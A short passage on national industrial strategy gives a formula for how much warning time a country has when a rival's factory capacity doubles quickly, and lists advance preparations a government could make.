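$$L = T \log_2 \frac{m}{d}$$

years. With $d$ at 5 per cent and $m$ at 50 per cent, they have 3.3 years if the expander's factories double every year, and 20 months if they double every six months. Sytsma recommends preparing such responses in advance. For a government, that could mean keeping some machine-tool and robot makers in business, approving sites for power stations early, and tracking other countries' orders for machinery. If changing the mix of industries still took two years, a country facing factories that double every six months would have to begin before it had seen the surge.
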